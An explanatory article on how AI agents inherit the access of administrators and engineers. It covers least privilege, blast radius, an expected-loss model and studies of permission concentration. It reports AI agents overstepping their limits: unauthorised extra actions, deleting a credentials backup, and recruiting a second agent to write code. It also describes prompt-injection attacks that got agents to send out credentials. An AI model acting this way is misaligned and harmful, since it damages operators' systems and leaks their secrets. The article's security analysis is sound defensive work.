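# High-privilege users and the risks of autonomous AI agents

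## What does it mean to run an AI agent with someone's access?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands or calling other software. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt a short definition from Simon Willison: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A language model picks an action, a surrounding program executes it and passes the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or a step limit ends it. The person who starts the agent and directs it is its operator. (Some security writers use "operator" for the company that deploys the agent, which is a different thing.)

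An agent needs access to do anything outside the conversation, and it usually gets that access from its operator. An administrator's agent can therefore do things that a clerk's agent cannot, even if both run the same model under the same instructions. This means much of the risk of deploying agents may come from those run by a fairly small number of people: system administrators, senior engineers, and researchers inside AI laboratories.

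### Accounts, credentials and permissions

A computer system that many people share needs a way to give them different powers. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) give the example of an airline. A reservations clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A colleague at the boarding gate may also print the full passenger list for the flights they are responsible for. The airline might withhold that list from the reservations clerk so that a police request for it has to go through the right level of management.

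Each of these people has an account, the record by which the system knows them. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is acting, and authentication is the check of that proof. Authorisation determines what the account may then do. A permission is one particular form of access, such as being able to read a file but not change it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication from authorisation because each maps to a different failure: an agent may hold a valid token and still have no authority for the specific action it is about to take.

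Permissions also differ in how long they last and whether anyone needs them. Standing access stays in force even when the holder isn't using it. An unused permission allows an action that the account doesn't take in practice, like a key to a building where the holder no longer works. People tend not to remove either kind, since an idle permission usually causes no trouble.

Saltzer and Schroeder called the holder of permissions a "principal" and treated it as the unit of accountability, so the way to find out who is responsible for an action is to look up whose account performed it. This works fairly well when each account represents one person. When an agent uses a person's account, the account represents both of them, and the system receiving a request may not be able to tell which one sent it.

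A high-privilege user is a person whose accounts can change or destroy systems that many others depend on. Examples include system administrators, who create and delete other people's accounts and reconfigure servers, and engineers who can change production (the live systems that customers use). At AI laboratories, they also include researchers who can access the training clusters (the large groups of computers used to train models) and the model weights (the files that make up a trained model). Rank is a poor guide to access, because a chief executive may have little technical access while a junior engineer on the night shift can have full access to the customer database.

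### What a coding agent inherits

Suppose an engineer opens a terminal, a window for typing commands, and starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a project folder. The operating system runs it under the engineer's account, as it would any other program the engineer starts. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the result: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

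The engineer asks the agent to fix the failing tests. The agent runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Each result enters the model's context and shapes the next step, and a longer job can involve dozens of such actions. This task requires access to little beyond the project's files and the test program.

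With one unrestricted shell command, an agent can contact the network, read secrets, rewrite the project's version history or install software, all with the user's privileges, according to *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a tighter design for coding agents. The secrets are often easy to find because engineers keep keys in environment variables (settings that every program started from the terminal can read) and in files such as the one where Amazon's cloud tools look for credentials. This saves them from typing a password for every command. If the cloud provider's command-line tool is already logged in as the engineer, the agent can use that login too. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Jason Clinton, deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, warns that an agent, including Anthropic's own, could delete a production resource through an engineer's browser or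 through that same command-line tool.

An agent running with someone's access has what security researchers call ambient authority, which is power that a program has because of where it runs, without anyone having granted it for the task. Whatever the agent loads can get this power too, including "skills", which are packages of written instructions and scripts that users often download from public registries. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) explains that many agent frameworks run skills directly on the user's machine, where a skill inherits the full privileges of the program that hosts it.

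An agent running with someone's access may use more of it than its task requires. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, built a small agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, gave it five tools, and ran it ten times without defences in each of four scenarios. In one, the agent used the more powerful shell in 40% of runs, though reading and writing files would have been enough. In another, where environment variables held secrets, it accessed them every time. These percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary work, because each comes from ten runs of a scenario designed to expose a weakness. The 100% figure mostly shows that nothing blocked the agent. The 40% figure is perhaps more informative, because the task didn't call for the shell.

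Coding agents come with checks on which actions go ahead, but these don't reduce what the engineer's account can reach. In Claude Code's manual mode, the engineer approves edits and commands. In the mode that is now the usual default, a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Anthropic notes that the boundary around the project folder is only a permission prompt, so a command the engineer approves can still write anywhere the engineer's account can. A stricter option, the sandbox, uses the operating system to confine the agent's shell commands. It is off by default, and even when it is on, its default settings let commands read most of the computer, including credential files.

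Mistakes are also harder to undo on remote systems. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the engineer can rewind, but no such copy exists for actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems. That gap is minor for someone whose terminal reaches only their own laptop. It matters more for high-privilege users, whose terminals more or less by definition reach further.

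### Three ways to give an agent access

Having the agent use the person's own credentials, as above, is the quickest arrangement to set up. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, describes it as a common and convenient model that lets the agent impersonate the user and act with broad access. Their main objection is that if the agent's commands run as the user, the organisation loses non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who did something.

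The second arrangement is a delegated token. The person signs in once and authorises a service to issue the agent a separate credential, which covers only some of the person's permissions (its scope) and expires after a set time. Claude Code's cloud sessions work roughly this way. Each session runs on a temporary machine with a short-lived credential that works only for that session. Requests to GitHub, where many teams keep their code, pass through a proxy that adds the real GitHub credential, so the machine running the agent never holds it. The proxy also blocks some requests, such as deleting a branch (a parallel line of work on the code).

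Delegation gives an agent only part of a person's access, but how much the agent can do still depends on who that person is. According to Anthropic, the branches a cloud session may update depend on the GitHub access the person connected, and a protection rule that the person can bypass does not stop the session either. A delegated token from an administrator can therefore still allow more than a colleague's full login. Goel points out that scoped tokens also need infrastructure to issue and manage them, and that narrow scopes can interfere with legitimate work.

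In the third arrangement, the agent has a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Its permissions depend on its job, regardless of who benefits from the work, so they aren't tied to the operator's own access. This can create a new problem if many people can instruct the same agent and some of them have less access than it does.

Clinton places these arrangements along a range. At one end, an employee at a keyboard uses an agent under their own credentials and answers for the outcome, as they would for anything else done with their login. At the other end, the agent runs under a service account with a single purpose and only the access that purpose requires. Accountability becomes ambiguous in the middle, where the agent uses a person's delegated identity in systems that the person is not watching. Clinton says everything Anthropic deploys sits at one of the two ends.

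The middle case should be the worst because the log may show a person's name beside an action that the person neither chose nor saw. When someone is at the keyboard, they saw the action or at least could have. With a service account, the log shows the agent's own name, and there is a written purpose to compare the action with. Microsoft wrote in security guidance from the same month that, after an incident, the logs might capture which tool ran, but nobody can establish who authorised the action, under what role, or whether it fell within the intended scope. Microsoft presents this as a common pattern and names no particular case, so it is practitioners' testimony rather than a measurement.

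NIST's specialists see an accountability gap at the human end of the range, where Clinton sees clear responsibility, probably because they are answering different questions. Company policy can hold an employee responsible for everything done under their login, even if no one can tell from the record whether the employee or the agent did it. An agent can also move away from the human end. Clinton puts Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, at that end because an employee directs it, but also notes that it increasingly runs in the cloud. If an engineer starts an agent at six in the evening and goes home, the agent is now in the middle of the range, even though its credentials are the same.

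### Least privilege and blast radius

Under the rule of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their first reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. Malice hardly comes into it, which makes the principle a good fit for agents that mean no harm and sometimes get things wrong. They also expected it to simplify investigations: if few programs hold a privilege, there are few to audit when someone misuses it. (A neighbouring principle in their list, a lock that needs two keys, underlies separation of duties, the rule that no one person can complete a sensitive operation alone.)

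*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent assigned to fix a failing test, which should not thereby gain write access to the pipeline, the automated system that builds and releases the code. The engineer who assigned the task may well have that access and need it for other work. Under least privilege, the agent therefore gets less access than its operator, and how much it gets depends on the task.

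It is hard to work out in advance how much access an agent needs. An administrator can list the permissions conventional software needs because it does what its programmers wrote, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict the required actions at deployment. In practice, teams are tempted to grant too much. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a broad read-only role because it is quick, find later that it should also fix the problems it reports, grant more access than the fix requires, and never revisit the decision.

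Blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. It doesn't measure how likely that damage is, so an agent with a very large blast radius may run for years without incident. Clinton estimates blast radius as scope times severity. Scope is how much the agent can touch, from one file to the whole organisation. Severity is how bad the damage would be, from an annoyance to a data exposure to a serious incident. Neither factor has units, so the multiplication is a reminder to consider both.

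Clinton's example is an agent that helps Anthropic respond to security incidents. It could read production logs with no personal data, post in Slack (the company's chat system), and draft a document for the post-incident review. It could not edit or delete anything, change permissions, or contact outside systems. The worst outcome the security team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted chat channel.

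In November 2025 the team moved this agent to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and changed nothing else. During an incident, before any human had joined, the agent found the root cause and used Slack to ask a second agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the resulting change before it went live, and Clinton puts the new worst case at an uploaded code change with a production log line in it. That is still small, but the estimate rose even though nobody had changed the permissions, which suggests that the original estimate was too low. The agent had been able to reach the second agent through Slack for as long as the two shared a chat system. An estimate of blast radius has to include what an agent can get done by asking, as well as what it can do with its own tools.

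If an on-call engineer had run the same model from a terminal to diagnose the same incident, the agent would have started with access to that engineer's files, keys and cloud login. If the engineer could change production, the worst case would have included the agent deleting the service it was supposed to help repair.

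## Why would the danger grow with the operator's access?

The worry about administrators running agents involves three claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that a mishap does more damage when the agent has broader access, which is nearly true by definition. The second is that most of the expected harm at an organisation comes from the few people with the broadest access. This is a quantitative claim, and the answer may differ between companies. People sometimes add a third claim, that high-privilege users are more careless with agents than everyone else. That would increase the danger, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because administrators could be much more careful than clerks and still account for most of the expected harm.

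### Broader access raises the ceiling

Because blast radius is a maximum, an extra permission can raise it but not lower it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves a version of this for chains of delegation, where a person starts an agent and that agent starts others. Each link has a scope (the resources it may touch) and a budget, which its actions use up according to how damaging each resource could be. If no link has a wider scope or a larger remaining budget than the one above it, an agent can damage only what its operator can damage.

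The proof takes only a few lines because the conclusion follows almost directly from the conditions. Those conditions can fail in practice, as they did when Anthropic's incident-response agent got a second agent to write code for it.

Average damage depends less predictably on access than maximum damage does. Permission to read the canteen menu adds nothing to the average, and permission to restore backups might lower it, since the agent could then repair its own mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". That is right about the worst case, but only a reasonable presumption about the average case.

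### Who carries the expected loss

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Multiplying the two by the number of sessions gives a yearly figure for each user, and adding up the users gives one for the organisation:

*expected loss = sessions × chance of a mishap per session × damage per mishap*

A session here is one run of an agent on a task, and a mishap is a session in which the agent does harm. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and every session has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mishap no matter who runs it. Ordinary staff run 200 sessions a year each, while developers and administrators run 1,000. These figures and the damages in the table are invented.

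| Group | People | Sessions a year | Expected mishaps a year | Damage per mishap | Expected loss a year | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff | 900 | 180,000 | 1.8 | $10,000 | $18,000 | 1% |
| Developers | 90 | 90,000 | 0.9 | $500,000 | $450,000 | 18% |
| Administrators | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1 | $20 million | $2 million | 81% |

The administrators are 1% of the staff and run less than 4% of the sessions, but their sessions account for about 81% of the expected loss. An administrator's session would have to be 40 times less likely to go wrong than a developer's, and 2,000 times less likely than a clerk's, to have the same expected loss.

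Anyone going by this company's incident log would conclude that the clerks, not the administrators, were the problem. Over ten years, the company would expect about 18 mishaps from ordinary staff and one from an administrator, with roughly a 37% chance of none from administrators. The $2 million is also an average of many years with no loss and a few with a $20 million loss, so a company that couldn't survive losing $20 million should worry more than the average suggests.

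Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, while the potential damage has grown with agents' access. A year before the post, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now routinely grants that access. If the likelihood falls by the same factor for everyone, the total loss falls but the administrators' share stays at 81%, because the shares depend only on differences between the groups.

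### When the conclusion fails

It doesn't take extreme assumptions to bring the administrators below half. Each row below changes one thing in the example and keeps the rest.

| Change to the example | Administrators' share of loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary staff's sessions are 100 times likelier to go wrong | 47% |
| Administrators run 200 sessions a year each | 46% |
| Administrators' sessions are 12 times less likely to go wrong | 26% |
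| An administrator's average mishap costs $1.1 million | 19% |
| Administrators' sessions are 40 times less likely to go wrong | 10% |

The $20 million is probably the weakest figure in the example. The formula needs the average loss over all of an administrator's mishaps, which is smaller than the blast radius because most mishaps won't use all the access available. If one administrator's mishap in twenty costs $20 million and the others cost $100,000, the average is about $1.1 million and developers become the main source of loss. So administrators may not carry most of the risk, even if an administrator's agent could destroy the company.

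The choice of product alone might change the chance of a mishap by a factor of 12. *SNARE* (2026) tested combinations of four coding agents and five models on harmless tasks designed to tempt them into unauthorised extra actions. The agents took such actions in about 20% of tasks overall, but the rate ranged from 4.8% for the best combination to 57.2% for the worst. The wording of a request also matters. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), removing a declaration of what the user had consented to raised Claude Code's rate of unauthorised actions from zero to 17.1% on otherwise matching tasks. Both tests set out to provoke the behaviour, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, and the ratios may not carry over either. Still, the results make it plausible that a careful operator with a good product could be several times safer than a careless one with a bad product, though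 a factor of 40 seems harder to reach.

Session length, by contrast, could raise the risk for operators with more access. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), US Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, assume that each consequential step has a chance *h* of doing harm. Over *T* steps, the chance of at least one harmful step is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. Doubling the steps slightly less than doubles this chance, although the economists describe it as growing faster than the number of steps. For small *h*, the difference from a doubling is negligible. If an administrator's agent takes 40 consequential steps in a session and a clerk's takes ten, the administrator's session is about four times as likely to include a harmful step, even if both operators are equally careful.

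### What the formula leaves out

The damage figure invites someone to go down a list of permissions and ask how bad each one would be. This misses permissions that are harmless singly and dangerous together. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to score the combinations. The method arranges a company's systems in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments, teams and individual resources. For any two actions, it finds the smallest unit that contains both resources and computes

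*d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)*

where *D* is the depth of that unit and *F* is a multiplier between 1 and 2 for sensitive resources. Before the multiplier, two actions that have only the whole company in common score 1/2, and each level further down divides the score by four. An agent's score is the highest among all the pairs of actions it can perform, including actions it could bring about through other agents it can influence. The company sets a limit on that score.

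In Parisel's worked example, one agent can write to the audit evidence kept by Compliance and read the legal holds (instructions to preserve documents that a dispute may need) kept by Legal. The two departments sit in different divisions and both resources have a multiplier of 1.75, so the pair scores 0.875, above the limit of 0.5. Either permission on its own might pass a normal review, but an agent with both could learn which documents a case depends on and then alter the audit record.

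By this measure, an administrator with access to sensitive systems in every division will exceed almost any useful limit. However, the score depends only on the two permissions that are farthest apart, so an administrator with two distant permissions can score the same as one with ten thousand. The measure is therefore better at flagging high-privilege users than at ranking them. Someone must also supply the tree, the labels and the limit, and Parisel tests the method on an invented company.

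A list of permissions also misses the power to approve other people's access. Someone who administers the login system may have no permission to open the payroll database but be able to grant it to anyone, themselves included. Parisel calls this gatekeeping, and checks for ways in which it can combine with influence between agents:

- An agent can approve another agent's access and also influence what that agent does.
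- An agent that needs approval can influence the agent that gives it.
- A chain of influence connects two areas that the company wants to keep apart.

The paper calls all of these "collusion", although the test checks only permissions, not intent. In its example of a manipulated approval, one agent requests a release and also writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding. Both agents score about 0.22, well under the limit, so checking each one separately would find nothing wrong.

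Parisel treats a single agent that can approve its own access as a separation-of-duties problem. An agent running as an administrator who can grant permissions has this problem from the start. The damage estimate for such an administrator should therefore cover all the access the account could grant, which may be far more than it has today.

High-privilege access can also include the power to switch off logs, backups and safeguards. Parisel's score is little help in assessing this danger because it gives no extra weight to deleting a resource over reading it, and its labels leave out availability and financial loss. Nagaraj and Lee's damage term is more useful because it includes recovery. They multiply the size of the harm by the fraction that the organisation fails to recover, and define recoverability as the chance of noticing the damage in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it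 once noticed.

In their simulation, recoverability is 0.85 on a normal day and 0.25 during an attack, so the lasting part of the same harm rises from 15% to 75%, a factor of five. These numbers are only illustrative. Logs help people notice harm and backups let them repair it, so an agent that can delete both could bring recoverability close to zero. Deleting them would also make everyone else's mishaps do more lasting harm until somebody restored the backups. The simple formula leaves out this effect because it calculates each user's loss separately.

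Finally, the formula expresses every kind of damage in dollars. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between a leaked customer record, a lost dollar and a breach of the rules, and that a reserve of money cannot compensate for an irreversible loss. This is a fair objection to using the formula to decide how much risk to accept, but it matters less for comparing groups of users, at least where administrators can do more of every kind of damage than other users.

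### How access scales each cause of harm

Anthropic sorts agent failures by whether they start with the user, the model, or an outsider. Broader access makes all three kinds more harmful, though in somewhat different ways.

A user may give a careless or malicious instruction. Anthropic's examples include telling the agent to get around an annoying check, to run a destructive command the user doesn't understand, or to cause harm deliberately. "Delete the environments we no longer use" is ambiguous whoever types it. If a developer's agent guesses wrong, a colleague may lose a test system, but an administrator's agent could delete the servers behind the company's website.

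A malicious administrator, by contrast, could already do the harm by hand, so an agent mostly saves them time. An agent adds more to the reach of someone with little access if it has more access than they do. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file system. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, so the damage depends on the agent's access and hardly at all on the insider's.

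The model may also take a harmful action that nobody asked for. *Overeager Coding Agents* gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files, which included two rubbish files and a backup of credentials. Three of the agents destroyed the backup. Technology Decisions' *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a similar failure by an agent with very little access. An AI assistant booking gym classes in Australia removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the change. With an administrator's access to the booking system, the same behaviour could have affected every customer instead of one.

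Most overreach in everyday coding probably does little harm. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found that agents exceeding the request made up about 10% of the misalignment episodes. Typically the agent changed code when the developer had only asked a question, or made additions nobody wanted, and developers could often undo the work. Damage outside the project is a greater concern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files, including demonstrated exploits, and 42% involved system files, personal files or secrets beyond the project. What an agent could damage or leak there depends on whose machine it is running on.

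An outsider can hide instructions in something the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes one against the code editor Cursor. The attacker put instructions in a support ticket, and the agent that read it leaked secrets from the code repository or Amazon cloud credentials from the developer's computer. The attack worked only if the developer had turned off approval prompts. An attacker gets much more from the same ticket if the stolen credentials belong to someone who runs the production systems.

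The instructions can also arrive through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work but also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, which it did in 24 of 25 runs. The request didn't look suspicious because it came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what the agent could read and where it could send data would have stopped the transfer.

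*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogued 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm in the wild and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. Most of the demonstrated attacks used prompt injection, but most of the harm in the wild came from agents' own decisions, such as acting on the wrong target or taking a drastic step without confirmation. This suggests that, so far, an administrator is at greater risk from the agent's own mistakes than from an attacker. The count probably misses some attacks, though. Anthropic points out that when hidden instructions get an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

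The chance of a mishap also differs between sessions, because attackers can choose their targets. If an administrator's credentials are worth more, attackers will try harder to get them, so the chance of a mishap rises along with the damage. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, lists access to external systems as a factor in both the likelihood and the impact of harm. An administrator can reduce the exposure by keeping the agent away from untrusted content.

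Nagaraj and Lee use the banking term "wrong-way risk" for factors that get worse together. In their simulation of a customer-service agent, an attack hits 3% of sessions, and in those sessions harmful steps become more likely, recovery gets worse and the blast radius grows. Multiplying the separate averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure is $1,775. The formula used for the invented company avoids this error if the damage figure is an average over all the mishaps that occur, including attacks. A company that estimates the damage from honest mistakes alone will underestimate it. The underestimate is likely to be largest for people with many unused permissions, which an agent doing routine work may never touch but an attacker would look for.

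## How concentrated is access in real organisations?

The invented company had ten administrators among 1,000 employees, and they could do far more damage than anyone else. Access may be much less neatly divided in real organisations. Most available measurements come from companies that sell security products, and they cover several different things that are easy to confuse.

### Unused permissions

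In March 2026 the security companies Oso and Cyera published an analysis of 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in workplace applications. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days. About 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data, and 13% could reach regulated data such as financial and health records.

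Oso counts a permission as used if the worker performs that type of action at least once. Someone who can read a thousand documents has fully used that permission after reading one, so unopened files don't inflate the 96%. Oso counts individual records separately, and found that workers accessed 9% of the sensitive data available to them.

Idle accounts seem to inflate the headline figure in Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026). In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers take any action over 90 days, and those who do use 17% of their permissions. Together, these numbers would imply that about 0.7% of permissions are used, rather than the 4% implied by the title. Perhaps the 4 in 100 describes a typical application, and a few popular ones raise the overall average. For people who actually work in an application, 83% is the better estimate of unused permissions.

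Both companies benefit from alarming results. Oso sells software that restricts what agents may do, and Cyera sells tools for finding and protecting sensitive data. Graham Neray, Oso's chief executive, recalls in Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* having promised the team a shaved head if the hypothesis of excessive permissions turned out wrong. That isn't a neutral starting point, but the general finding is probably right. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* gives an even lower figure for cloud infrastructure, where only 1% of granted permissions see any use. (Microsoft also sells security products.)

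The companies in the sample already pay for tools to manage access. Neray argues in Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) that the average company is therefore "almost certainly worse". This is plausible, but some companies may buy such tools because their permissions are in an unusually bad state.

None of this shows that access is concentrated. If anything, the 31% figure suggests that access is widespread, because in a company of 1,000 it would mean that 310 people could change or destroy something sensitive. But the figure doesn't distinguish between a salesperson who can delete a few customer records and an administrator who can delete all of them.

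Cyera's separate analysis of Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records, is more useful here. Salesforce's "Modify All Data" permission lets its holder read, change and delete every record in the company's environment, regardless of the normal sharing rules. In most of the organisations Cyera examined, around 5% of users had administrative access, but in several the share was close to 30%. The invented company would have 50 administrators at the first rate and 300 at the second, and with 300 it would be hard to say that the danger comes from a few people.

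Oso and Cyera blame this partly on profiles, which are fixed bundles of permissions that a company assigns to everyone in a role. Over 80% of access in the environments they studied came through profiles. When one person needs a new permission, the easy fix is to add it to the profile, which gives it to everyone else with that profile too.

Some of the most powerful accounts may not belong to people. Microsoft counts ten "workload identities" (roughly, service accounts) for every human one, and warns that companies often leave them inactive or give them too much access. A count of administrators would not include an agent that runs under one of these accounts.

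### Why an agent may use what its operator doesn't

Neray says unused permissions rarely caused trouble because people are slow, use judgement and don't want to lose their jobs. Habit probably matters too. Most people learn the few screens they need for their work and never find out what else their account can do.

An agent doesn't have these habits. Suppose a sales manager asks one to remove duplicate customer records. The manager would have merged them one at a time on the usual screen, but the agent may write a script that deletes records in bulk. If the manager's profile includes "Modify All Data", the script will run on the whole company's records. The manager might not have known the permission existed. A prompt injection could also steer an agent to such a permission.

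Oso takes this too far in its press release by predicting that agents "will exercise every capability available to them". The study measured only human workers. The report does compare a human team accessing 9% of records in 90 days with an agent accessing 100% in seconds, but Oso labels the comparison as illustrative and not a finding. An agent tidying a spreadsheet has no obvious reason to open the payroll system. Even in Goel's experiment, the agent did not use the unnecessarily powerful shell in most runs.

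So dormant permissions are more likely to be used when an agent gets the account, but these studies don't measure how much more likely.

### Heavy users and data loss

Some of the most quoted figures on concentration come from Proofpoint, which sells software for detecting data leaks. Its report *The 2025 Data Security Landscape* (2025) found that, on average, 1% of users account for 76% of data-loss events. The data come from companies that ran Proofpoint's software between April 2024 and May 2025, but the report does not give the number of users.

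It is unclear how many of these events involved an actual loss. The previous edition, Proofpoint's *The 2024 Data Loss Landscape* (2024), attributes 88% of "data loss events" to 1% of users in its summary, but calls the same events alerts in the main text. An alert means that someone's action matched a detection rule. Almost half of the alerts on employees' computers came from copying files to a USB drive or uploading them to the web, and some of this activity was presumably legitimate. The drop from 88% to 76% may not reflect a real change, because the two editions may have counted differently.

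Another problem is that rare events look concentrated even when everyone is equally likely to cause them. If a company of 5,000 people has 50 alerts in a month, chance alone will spread them over about 50 people, so 1% of the staff will account for all of them. Chance explains less of the concentration if there are many alerts per person, but Proofpoint doesn't say how many there are. Proofpoint expects the members of the 1% to change from month to month, so they are a poor match for a company's administrators, who mostly stay the same.

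For the 2024 edition, Proofpoint also asked 600 security professionals which users posed the greatest risk of data loss, allowing more than one answer. About 63% chose employees with access to sensitive data, such as HR and finance staff, 51% chose IT users with privileged access, and 19% chose researchers and developers. Respondents in the United States, and those in manufacturing and technology, put IT users first. These are opinions about leaks, and a survey about destroyed systems might well have produced a different order. A Proofpoint press release confusingly puts HR and finance professionals under the heading of "privileged users", although they can leak sensitive data but usually can't shut down the systems that hold it.

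AI use is similarly uneven. LayerX, which sells software for monitoring and controlling employees' use of AI, found in its *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) that the median user had 12 AI conversations, the average user had 36, and the top 5% had at least 144 each. The report doesn't give the number of people covered. Only 48% of employees had used AI at all, so the median must exclude non-users, and the top 5% of users would be roughly 2.4% of the workforce.

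LayerX doesn't report what share of conversations came from the top 5% of users, but we can work out a range from its other figures. If these users had at least 144 conversations each and the average was 36, their share was at least 20%. It was at most about 84%, because users between the median and the top 5% had at least 12 conversations each and everyone else had at least one. The low end of this range is far below Proofpoint's 76%.

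One of LayerX's figures has also changed meaning as people repeated it. Its table shows that the longest 5% of *conversations* contained at least 18 prompts. The report's summary attributes the 18 prompts to the top 5% of *users*, and The Hacker News (2026) describes the employees with the most conversations as averaging 18 prompts in each. The table doesn't support this, because the long conversations may have come from other people.

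OpenAI, which wants companies to use more AI, has found similar gaps. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Revealed Who's Actually Winning at AI* reports that what OpenAI calls "frontier workers" send six times as many messages as the median employee. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) also reports that the tenth of firms that use AI most generate 8.3 times as much output per active user as typical firms.

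LayerX concludes that a small group of heavy users drives a disproportionate share of AI risk. But it measured how much people use AI, mostly in chats with assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot. About 6.5% of conversations contained sensitive data, most often personal details such as names and email addresses. The category that includes technical secrets, such as the keys and tokens that give access to other systems, appeared in fewer than 1%. A marketing assistant who drafts emails with ChatGPT all day could easily be in the top 5% of users without being able to damage any system.

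Connectors, which link an assistant to systems such as SharePoint, GitHub and Slack, are more relevant to agents. LayerX found that only 0.16% of users had used one, and these users had connected an average of 4.5 applications. This may be the most striking concentration in the report, although it is unclear whether these users were administrators or just enthusiasts.

The expected loss depends on how much heavy use, access to sensitive data and administrative access overlap in the same people. Suppose 5% of a company's 1,000 employees are heavy users of agents and 5% are administrators. If the two are unrelated, about two or three people will be both, compared with 50 if every administrator is a heavy user. This difference could change the answer, as it did at the invented company when administrators ran no more sessions than ordinary staff. LayerX, Proofpoint and Oso each measured something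 relevant, but for different groups of people.

### The accounts behind npm

Better evidence of concentration comes from outside the workplace, from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Programmers download this code in units called packages. Packages use other packages, so someone who installs one usually installs dozens more without choosing them. A package's maintainers are the people with permission to release new versions of it.

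Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, mapped 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainer accounts, using public data up to April 2018. They define the reach of a package *p*, written *PR(p)*, as the set of packages that depend on it directly or through others. The reach of a maintainer *m* combines the reach of all the packages that *m* can release:

*MR(m) = ⋃ PR(p), over every package p that m maintains*

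Using the union avoids counting a package twice when it depends on several of the same person's packages.

The researchers found 391 npm maintainers, about 0.2% of the total, who could each affect more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015. Together, 20 accounts could reach more than half of npm. The researchers chose these accounts one at a time, each time adding the one that reached the most new packages. This method doesn't always find the best combination, so a different set of 20 might reach even more.

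This study, by researchers mostly at a university, measured actual permissions across a complete population and found far more concentration than any of the workplace studies. It has limits as a measure of danger, because many projects lock their dependencies to a particular version, so a malicious release wouldn't reach them straight away. At least one of the largest accounts is also probably shared by several Microsoft developers. npm is an extreme case, because so many other packages depend on its most popular ones. A company's internal systems may have a few accounts with similarly wide reach, such as those that control logins or software releases, but there is no reason to expect the same proportions.

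Attackers have since used single accounts to compromise widely used software packages. Krebs on Security (2025) describes how, in September 2025, a maintainer named Josh Junon received a fake email about updating his two-factor authentication and entered his details on a copy of the npm website. The attackers used his account to add malicious code to at least 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. On 31 March 2026, an attacker released malicious versions of axios, a package with about 100 million weekly downloads. CyberScoop reported that the attacker had hijacked the lead maintainer's account. According to Datadog Security Labs, 174,000 other packages depend on axios, and the malicious versions, which gave the attacker remote control of computers that installed them, were available for about three hours.

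The damage in the 2025 case was tiny compared with what the attackers could have done with the account. Their code only tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments, and Junon began cleaning up the packages within hours. Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant, found it remarkable that the attackers had not been more ambitious.

An agent on a maintainer's computer may already have the login that these attackers had to steal. Publishing a package then takes a single command, as Zimmermann and colleagues note, unless npm requires further proof of identity.

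Concentration also makes defence easier. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that if npm vetted about 140 maintainers, the average package would rely on half as many unvetted maintainers. A company with 50 powerful accounts could similarly give those accounts much closer attention than it could give every account.

### Who sabotages systems

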